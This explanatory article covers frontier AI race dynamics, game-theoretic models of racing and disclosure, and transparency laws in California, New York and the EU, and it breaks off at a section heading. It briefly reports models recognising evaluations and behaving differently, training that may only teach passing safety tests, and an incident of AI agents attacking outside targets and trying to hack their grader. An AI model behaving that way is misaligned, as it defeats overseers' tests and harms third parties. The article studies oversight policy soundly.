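# Transparency requirements for frontier AI training and deployment as a response to race dynamics

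## Why secrecy among competing AI developers led to calls for disclosure

Transparency requirements for frontier AI require the developers of the most capable AI models to disclose facts about how they train, test and use those models. Some are laws, and others are voluntary commitments by companies. Supporters cite several reasons for them, including public trust and the effects of competition. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are racing to build the most capable AI, and each knows only part of what the others are doing. A company that suspects its rivals of skimping on safety has a reason to do the same, and a government may learn that a model has a dangerous ability only after the product is on sale.

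A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. Months can pass between the first plan for a model and its release to customers, and for most of that time nearly all the important information about it stays inside the company.

### One model, from plan to release

When a developer plans a new model, its managers decide how much computing power to use, which data and methods to train it with, and when to finish. Outsiders can guess at a company's resources from its data centres, but they do not see the plan, and often never will. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly because of commercial sensitivity.

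The next step is the training run, the computation that sets the model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In a long first stage, the training software adjusts the parameters until the model predicts text well. Later stages include fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Only the developer knows how many FLOP the run took, which methods worked and what went wrong. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models in 2026. The public knows about this because the two companies chose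 to report it.

During and after training, staff run evaluations, which are tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could give real help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer picks the tests, decides how much effort to put into drawing out the ability, and sees the failed attempts as well as the final score. Even the developer's knowledge is limited, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently in use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this may be more common than the company believes. Outsiders know even less. Cotra, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR, observes that they can hardly tell whether a company's training made its models safer or only taught them to do well on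 the published safety tests.

A company may deploy a model internally before releasing it to customers, or without ever releasing it. Staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. Many people in the field worry most about this last use, called AI research automation, because each model could shorten the time until the next. Rivals and regulators may not know that the model exists. Anthropic's report for August 2026 discusses unreleased models and the review that precedes internal deployment, but the company published it with redactions.

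Customers, journalists and competitors can try a model only once the developer releases it externally. The developer usually publishes a model report, or system card, at the same time, with test results and a description of safeguards. By then it has already decided how to train the model, how long to test it and whether to use it in-house.

### Two companies that would both rather be careful

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, each have a model almost ready. Each can spend three more months on tests and safeguards, or cut that work short and release now. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for Alder, on an arbitrary scale. Birch's numbers mirror them.

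| | Birch takes care | Birch cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Alder takes care | 4 | 0 |
| Alder cuts corners | 3 | 2 |

If two competing developers, Alder and Birch, both take care, they share the market and both products are safe. If only Alder takes care, it loses customers to Birch and still faces the danger from Birch's model. If only Alder cuts corners, it wins some customers, but its own model may cause a disaster.

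Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each do best when both take care, but neither can see what the other is doing. If Alder takes care, its payoff is 4 if Birch also takes care and 0 if Birch cuts corners. If Alder cuts corners, its payoff is 3 if Birch takes care and 2 if Birch cuts corners. Let *p* be the probability, as Alder judges it, that Birch is taking care. Taking care then brings Alder 4*p* on average, while cutting corners brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so care is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each company thinks the other is equally likely to take care or cut corners, both cut corners, although each would prefer that neither did. Race dynamics are pressures of this sort, which lead developers or states to move faster, or with less care, than they would if they could count on their rivals to hold back too.

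Game theorists call Alder and Birch's situation an assurance game, because the players lack only assurance about each other. The problem becomes much harder if the reward for cutting corners alone rises from 3 to 5. Cutting corners then brings Alder 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at every probability, so Alder will cut corners even when it is certain that Birch is careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used that name for the companies' position. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing that a rival is careful does not by itself change a player's choice. The players need an agreement with some penalty for breaking it, and disclosure helps by exposing breaches. Researchers have built much more complex formal models of AI races, but much of the argument over disclosure already depends on which of these two simple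 games better describes the companies' position.

### What the developers themselves report

People inside the companies have described this pressure. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause development if the risks grew, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026). On 28 July employees of several competing companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatures, and a few days later the programmer Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

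The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society might need the option to buy time. But each company and each country, they wrote, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, should the need arise, but did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Leo Gao of OpenAI was blunter in a personal comment: "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary, meaning that each party knows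 the others hold this view and knows that they know it of one another. OpenAI as a company took a similar position. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, quotes its statement that acceleration may at some point be so high that the world will need to pace it.

The signatories' request depends on disclosure, though they did not explicitly ask for it. A government cannot control the pace of automated research without knowing how fast it is moving, and the companies now hold most of that knowledge.

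In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) warned that companies competing for business can drag one another into a "race to the bottom" that worsens the dangers of AI. He gave two reasons for slowing the growth of capabilities. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Current models can teach them a great deal, and he believed that even an extra year or two of work on them could greatly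 reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee; companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress; and democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He called the embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and in October it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR this access. Amodei wanted outside evaluators because Anthropic decides what goes into its published reports, even though they run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand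 His Models*, read that sentence as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader has an obvious interest in everyone else slowing down. This suspicion applies less to the employees' statement, because people at companies with quite different positions in the race signed it. Still, people can say they would slow down if others did without having to act on it. The statement and Amodei's essay are good evidence that people in charge of frontier research feel the pressure of the race, but much weaker evidence that they would take more care if it lifted.

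### What supporters expect of disclosure

Disclosure could reassure rivals, which in the example of Alder and Birch would raise *p*. Cotra says that competitors find it very hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's work mainly from public papers, system cards and risk reports. Researchers at one company read another's reports to see how it handles safety training or monitoring. She complains that these documents seldom give enough detail for a reader to copy a method and find out whether it works. She wants that detail to help build common safety standards, but it would also let a company judge whether its rival is taking care. However, if Birch's report shows that it skipped its tests, *p* falls, and Alder has more reason to skip its own.

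Another hope is that openness will reward developers for being careful. Amodei calls this the "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the table, this would increase the reward for care, so it could help even in a prisoner's dilemma, where reassurance could not. It requires disclosure because recruits and customers can reward only the care they can see. *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation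 used the same argument to support a federal disclosure bill.

The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own recollection, and he has an interest in the claim because it justifies his company's strategy. He also concedes that the leading company influences the others most, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, responds that a company racing for the lead to set an example induces its rivals to race for the lead as well, and he considers the safety standard being offered woefully inadequate. He worries less about a second problem, that recruits may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic and so give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to applicants.

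Disclosure would also give governments warning of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that every frontier developer publish a safety framework explaining how it evaluates catastrophic risks, along with system cards and regular reports on its overall level of risk. California and New York already require some of this by law. The value of a warning depends on when it comes. If officials learn only at release that a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, they have no time to get the flaws repaired before customers have the model. Learning of it during internal deployment might give them weeks or months. The acceleration that the July signatories feared would also appear first inside the companies, in the share of research done by AI systems, so a system card issued at release could come too late to be useful.

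The remaining purpose of disclosure is to make a later slowdown verifiable. This idea predates the events of 2026. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 2, proposed that dangerous-capability evaluations should trigger pauses across companies. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 98 per cent agreed that developers should run such evaluations, and 93 per cent thought that a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. No company could rely on such an arrangement without some knowledge of the others' results, and Amodei wants embedded evaluators to fill that gap. Cotra thinks the science is not yet ready for verification. She considers companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI still too general and imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute, and she wants companies and investigators to produce and publish far more evidence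 before anyone sets up a system to audit it.

### What a rival learns

All four hopes face the same objection, that rivals read the disclosures too and may learn methods from them. Representative Don Beyer, a sponsor of the federal bill, told Bloomberg Government that he wanted some insight into how companies train and test their models, but did not want them to give away "their secret sauce, their algorithm, their math". Even if a disclosure leaves out the algorithm, a rival can learn from it how far ahead the developer is. Suppose Alder publishes a careful evaluation showing that its new model can do most of the work of its research staff. Birch learns that Alder tests its models properly, but also that Alder may soon be out of reach. Birch may then cut its own tests to work faster and try to catch up.

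Anthropic acted on a version of this worry in the autumn of 2026. It had given METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, a direct measure of the danger described in *Pacing the Frontier*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. The company said the purpose was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

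If Anthropic judged correctly, much of the evidence that would best help the public understand the danger would also have helped competitors go faster. The company may also have withheld more than necessary in its own interest. METR, which saw the material, could report that Anthropic had redacted it and whether the findings depended on it, but readers outside the company cannot judge how much of it a rival could have used.

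## How knowing a rival's position changes the risks of a race

Anthropic redacted METR's report to prevent pursuit, in which a company speeds up its work after learning something about a competitor. Such knowledge could also slow a company down. A company that learns it is hopelessly behind may ease off, and one that learns it is well ahead may spend the extra time on tests. Researchers have built mathematical models of AI races to work out which reaction prevails. In the best-known model, the race is safer when competitors know less, which is an uncomfortable result for supporters of disclosure.

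### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the safety levels the losing teams chose.

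A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. If *e* = 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The runner-up can still win if it cuts its own safety far enough. When the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up must go just below *s* − *D* to overtake, and its payoff is then about *s* − *D*, the chance that its own hurried AI works. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the runner-up gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking therefore pays only if

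*s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which is the same as *s* > *D*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the runner-up to overtake, so it sets its safety at *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With enmity at its maximum of 1, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of only 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 0.8. A lead of 0.8 reduces that probability to 0.2. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and any lead of 0.5 or more allows complete safety. If the two best teams are exactly level, the winner takes no precautions at all. The runner-up never wins in this model, but it raises the risk of disaster by being close enough to threaten the leader.

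### What changes when the teams know less

The average risk depends on how often races are close. Armstrong and colleagues assigned each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. When *µ* is small, teams differ little in capability and a team can gain a great deal by skimping on safety, while capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large. The researchers then compared public knowledge of capabilities with two other cases.

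In one case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than watching a rival win, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and its AI is now less safe in those cases, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that figure is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

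In the other case, private information, each team knows its own capability *x* and nothing about the other teams. Its safety level is then *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they seldom win, so they have little to lose by making their rare victories dangerous.

For two teams, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

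| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Nobody knows anything | Each knows only itself | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition throughout. Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge depends on enmity and *µ*. At maximum enmity, public knowledge is never safer, and at *µ* = 4 it makes a disaster almost three times as likely. At an enmity of 0.5, it is safer until *µ* reaches about 1.7 and more dangerous after that. Public knowledge is more dangerous at high *µ* because a reckless winner can emerge whenever the two best teams are close together, and the chance of that shrinks only as 1/*µ*. Under private information, a reckless winner must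 be weak, which means every team must be weak, and the chance of that shrinks faster, as 1/*µⁿ*.

When teams' positions are public, adding competitors raises the risk, because the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. At *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.67 to 0.83. When positions are private, extra teams can lower the risk if *µ* is large, since the best of many teams is unlikely to be weak.

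Legislators can do little with the finding about complete ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues argued that this case was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. A company that sells frontier models today has a fair idea of what they can do. Taken literally, the finding would even count against a developer testing its own model, since the developer would learn how capable it is. But their theoretical model leaves out much of the purpose of testing, because each team sets its level of safety once and cannot find and fix faults. For disclosure, the relevant comparison is between private and public knowledge, and the theoretical model does not show that either is safer in general.

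### When a small lead does not settle the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model the team with the higher score wins for certain, however small the difference. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, considered this extreme. Real projects depend on luck and on choices between research paths that nobody can rank in advance. They kept the rest of the model, with two teams, and made the winner partly random. If one team's score is ahead by *g*, it wins with probability

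1 / (1 + exp(−*mg*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss. With a lead in score of 0.2, the team in front wins about 55 per cent of the time at *m* = 1, 77 per cent at *m* = 6 and 98 per cent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit the model turns back into the original one.

Publishing capabilities now has two opposing effects. Teams that learn they are far apart take more precautions, because cutting corners would hardly help the laggard and the leader has room to be careful. Teams that learn they are close together compete harder and take fewer precautions. In a very decisive race, the harm from close pairs outweighs the benefit from distant ones. As the race becomes less decisive, cutting corners does less to raise a team's chance of winning. Teams that know they are far apart respond to this quickly and become much safer, so only the close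 pairs remain dangerous. Teams that know nothing about their rival respond more slowly, because they can never be sure that the race is effectively over.

In their simulation with *e* = 0.9 and *µ* = 1.44, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when *m* was above about 6. Below that it was safer, and when *m* was close to zero nobody took any risks, whatever they knew. Complete ignorance was at least as safe as the alternatives at every level of decisiveness. The figure of 6 may not apply to other races, and it is less well supported than the argument for why a threshold exists. With these values of *e* and *µ*, Armstrong and colleagues' original formulas for a perfectly decisive race give almost the same risk for public and private knowledge, about 0.49, so their result was already marginal in this setting. A race with a larger *µ* could well have a different threshold.

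Emery and colleagues suggest that how decisive a race is depends on where progress comes from. If developers get ahead mainly by putting more computing power into well-known methods, the current gap between them is a good guide to who will win. If they are still searching for the right algorithm among many candidates, a laggard may find it first. The same disclosure might therefore ease a race at one stage and intensify it at another. In a plain-language summary of the work, Emery-Xu (formerly Emery), Park and Trager concluded that revealing capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They also warned against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

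The summary also includes an empirical argument that leading AI companies regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety research, contrary to what the 2013 model suggests. This is weak evidence, because a company can fund a great deal of safety research and still shorten the tests on its next product when a rival gets close.

In the original model only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing team's AI could be dangerous too. Emery and colleagues also tried a version in which overall safety depends on both teams' precautions. The risk rose as the loser's precautions counted for more. Each team then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness and leaves more of the precautions to the other, much as countries leave it to each other to cut carbon emissions.

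### Seeing what a rival does

In both models, teams learn from disclosures how capable their rivals are, but they choose their own precautions without seeing anyone else's. Alder, the company in the earlier example, had a different problem, because it could have known exactly how capable Birch was and still have been unsure whether Birch was taking precautions.

Some disclosures mostly reveal capability, such as the score on a difficult test, the number of FLOP in a training run, or the share of a company's research that its AI systems carry out. These change a rival's estimate of the gap *D*. Others mostly reveal conduct, such as how long the company tested a model, what safeguards it installed, or whether it postponed a release. These change the rival's estimate of *p*, the probability that the other company is being careful. A legislator who wants to reassure competitors without provoking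 them to try to catch up would prefer to require only disclosures about conduct, but many documents, such as Alder's careful evaluation of its new model, reveal both.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) began from this exchange and asked why firms with such preferences might still fail to stop. In their model, each of two firms improves its technology at a constant speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The more advanced technology creates a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the risk lasts only while at least one firm is still improving its technology.

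While the risk is low, each firm keeps racing whatever the other does. Beyond a certain point, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, once racing alone, will also do better by stopping. This works without a treaty or inspector, as long as each firm can see what the other is doing and is confident that it reasons the same way.

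Fudenberg and Koh then considered a case in which a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind, and the danger continues because its rival is still going. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can improve on alone) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop, so slow news makes disaster possible but not inevitable. When news is fast, both firms stop, but later than they should, by an amount proportional to the delay.

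In one worked example, disaster would strike after one unit of time on average, yet endless racing becomes self-sustaining only if news that a firm has stopped takes more than 15 units on average to reach its rival. The firms in the example care a great deal about the distant future, so even a small chance that the rival learns of the stop in time makes stopping worthwhile. This tolerance for slow news depends heavily on the assumption that both firms are known to be rational.

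Better monitoring can do harm when each firm suspects that its rival might never stop, whatever happens. If the two have a chance to stop together on a known date, each is tempted to keep going until it has seen the other stop. When news travels slowly, this waiting is risky because the danger continues in the meantime. Faster news reduces that risk, but if both firms wait, neither stops. When news is very fast, the problem disappears again because a firm can stop first and expect a prompt response. In the worked example, a firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational rather than the type that never stops. The two can stop together if the average delay is three units, but with a delay of one unit they never stop in any equilibrium. With half a unit, stopping becomes possible again. By the paper's formulas, this trap exists only when that chance is between roughly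 7 and 12 per cent, a narrow range that matters more for rivals who deeply distrust each other than for companies whose staff sign joint statements.

A company can already see its rivals' released products, but not their internal deployment. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this gap. In its model, firms can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate slower than the firms' top speed. The firms are pacing when they advance together no faster than safety research does. Each firm's newest model stays hidden for a fixed lag until the firm deploys it, so a firm that secretly speeds up has the whole lag before its rival can react. If safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, a six-month lag lets that firm gain a lead worth three months of work at full speed.

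Whether a lag in detecting a breach prevents cooperation depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, no firm will keep pacing even with a very short lag, because it gains more by racing. When the risk is high, the firms can sustain pacing at any lag. At intermediate risk, the threat that a rival will start racing once it discovers a breach can sustain pacing, but only if the lag is below a certain length. At every lag there is also an equilibrium in which both firms race, so visibility makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh name embedded evaluators like METR's as one way to shorten the lag.

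The evaluators would disclose a company's capability, but repeated results would also show how fast the company is advancing, which is the conduct a pacing agreement would govern. A rival that sees one test score learns how far ahead the company is, and a rival that sees scores every month can also tell whether the company is keeping to the agreement.

Detecting misconduct helps only if someone acts on it. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modelled a population of developers who race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever earns most. Unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and avoid the cost of precautions, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Their unsafe behaviour may also be detected in any round, in which case they earn nothing for that round.

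In a short race, detecting unsafe play made little difference. The standard example has a final prize of 10,000 over 100 rounds, or 100 per round, while the whole market in any one round is worth only 4. A developer who loses a round's earnings therefore loses almost nothing compared with the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher penalty, in which a developer caught once loses the benefits of all later rounds too, and the results for short races did not change. The outcome depends instead on the risk of a setback. If everyone plays unsafe, each pair shares the prize at 1.5 times the safe rate, so they all do worse than under safe play only when the probability of avoiding a setback is below two-thirds, meaning a risk above 33 per cent. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, so unsafe play keeps spreading until the risk reaches about 78 per cent. Between 33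 and 78 per cent, the population becomes unsafe even though everyone would be better off playing safe.

In a very long race, such as Han and colleagues' example of a million rounds, the final prize is spread over so many rounds that what developers gain in each round matters more. The probability of being caught taking shortcuts then largely determines how they behave. Han and colleagues also found conditions in long races under which less monitoring would raise welfare, although their measure of welfare counts only what the developers earn. The result about short races matters more for disclosure law. If companies believe that a decisive prize is close, exposing their shortcuts will not restrain them unless exposure puts the prize at risk.

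### An experiment with people

All of this is theory, and evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers play an online game for small sums of money, each as a company in a technological race against one competitor. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe moves,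 to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, would predict their choices. Neither prediction was supported. Participants chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Those in a 10 per cent group, added later, chose it 64 per cent of the time, a small to moderate difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

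The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that participants responded to their rival's last move. Among those who had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (a rise in log-odds of 0.607, *p* = 0.002). Somebody who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65 per cent of the time. This fits the pattern of an assurance game. The registered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, gives a weaker effect of 0.282 that just misses the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057).

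The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Each step a player was ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe (−0.296 in log-odds, *p* = 0.048), but only when both players had just played Safe. The result is no longer statistically significant if the analysis excludes each player's first move, and after a player's own Unsafe move the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and say that they do not establish cause and effect.

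Another reason not to read the experiment as a test of transparency is that every participant could see the rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk in every round. The results show how people respond to this information, but not whether they would have acted more safely without it. A version with three groups, in which participants saw only progress, only moves, or neither, would test this directly.

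### How well the assumptions fit today's developers

In the models by Armstrong and by Emery and their colleagues, whoever crosses the finishing line first takes the prize. Frontier companies sell one AI model after another, and several earn money at the same time, which is closer to the steady profits in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But if the automation of AI research that *Pacing the Frontier* warned of arrives, a small lead could grow into a large one without further luck. That would make the race more decisive and bring it closer to the conditions under which publishing capabilities is dangerous. How far the companies have moved in that direction is a matter of judgement and may change from year to year.

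The assumption that precautions slow progress is reasonably realistic, as the slowing of reinforcement learning at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests. The score *c* − *s* implies that every precaution reduces progress by the same amount, which is less plausible because some safety work also makes a product more reliable and easier to sell.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster fits frontier AI poorly. Several companies have frontier models in use at once, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident attacked outside targets even though no one had won a race. Emery and colleagues' version, in which the losers' precautions also matter, is more realistic and more pessimistic. *To regulate or not* and the laboratory experiment are unrealistic in a different way, because in their main versions a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk. A company that imposes danger on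 everyone else has less reason to be careful than the players in those games.

The companies know their own capabilities well and their rivals' released products fairly well, but they know much less about what their rivals use internally. None of the three information cases describes this exactly. The model with a deployment lag comes closest, but it has only two firms. At least four companies are racing, and having more companies makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader.

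*Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again, which no AI company could credibly promise. Fudenberg and Koh expect a wider range of outcomes when stops are reversible. The threat to resume could keep both firms racing longer than they otherwise would, or could make them stop earlier. Either way, rivals would need to keep checking that a company was still paused, rather than rely on a single report.

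These models all assume that the players know how the risk depends on their actions, and so agree about the danger. This may be their most doubtful assumption. Real developers disagree about the danger, and a company that thinks the risk is small will treat a competitor's pause as a chance to get ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, whether pacing is possible at all depends on the level of risk, so evidence that convinced a sceptical company the danger was real might change its behaviour more than any information about its rivals.

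## What laws and bills require developers to disclose

In the models of AI races, a developer's capability is either public or private, but legislators can require a company to publish one document and send another only to officials, and can set a deadline for each. California, New York and the European Union have all done this for frontier developers. The two American laws are nearly identical, and both are far milder than the bills they came from.

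### From safety duties to disclosure

California's legislature first passed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to build in a full shutdown switch, put safety protocols in place before training began and hire independent auditors every year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Penalties would have reached up to 10 per cent of the cost of a model's computing for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing, and a group of academic experts began preparing advice for the state.

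The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers, collect incident reports and encourage outside evaluation. A few weeks later, Anthropic published *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. Its proposal would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and a system card for each new model. It would also make it illegal to lie about complying with the framework. To exempt small companies, Anthropic suggested a cut-off of either around $100 million in annual revenue or around $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital equipment.

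SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, follows much the same design. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, but SB 53 does not require a shutdown switch or audits, and it imposes no duties before training.

New York similarly narrowed its law in about three months. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The version she signed banned the deployment of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. The amended act of March 2026 dropped the ban, the audit and a section protecting whistleblowers, and it cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

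The California and New York entries below follow the statutory texts, as given in AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53* (2025), and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The European entries combine the AI Act of 2024 with the Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
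|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most duties fall only on "large" developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk" (by default, those above 10²⁵ FLOP) |
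| Published | Safety framework, and a model report by the day of release | The same | Summary of training content. Code signatories also publish summaries of their framework and model reports where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Filed with officials | Incident reports, and summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same, plus a statement of owners and contacts | Technical documents on request, and incident reports. Code signatories also file their full framework and model reports |
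| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours for the same imminent risks | "Without undue delay". Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
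| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, and whatever other laws require | The same | Code signatories may cut sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards, from what they publish |

### What the two states require

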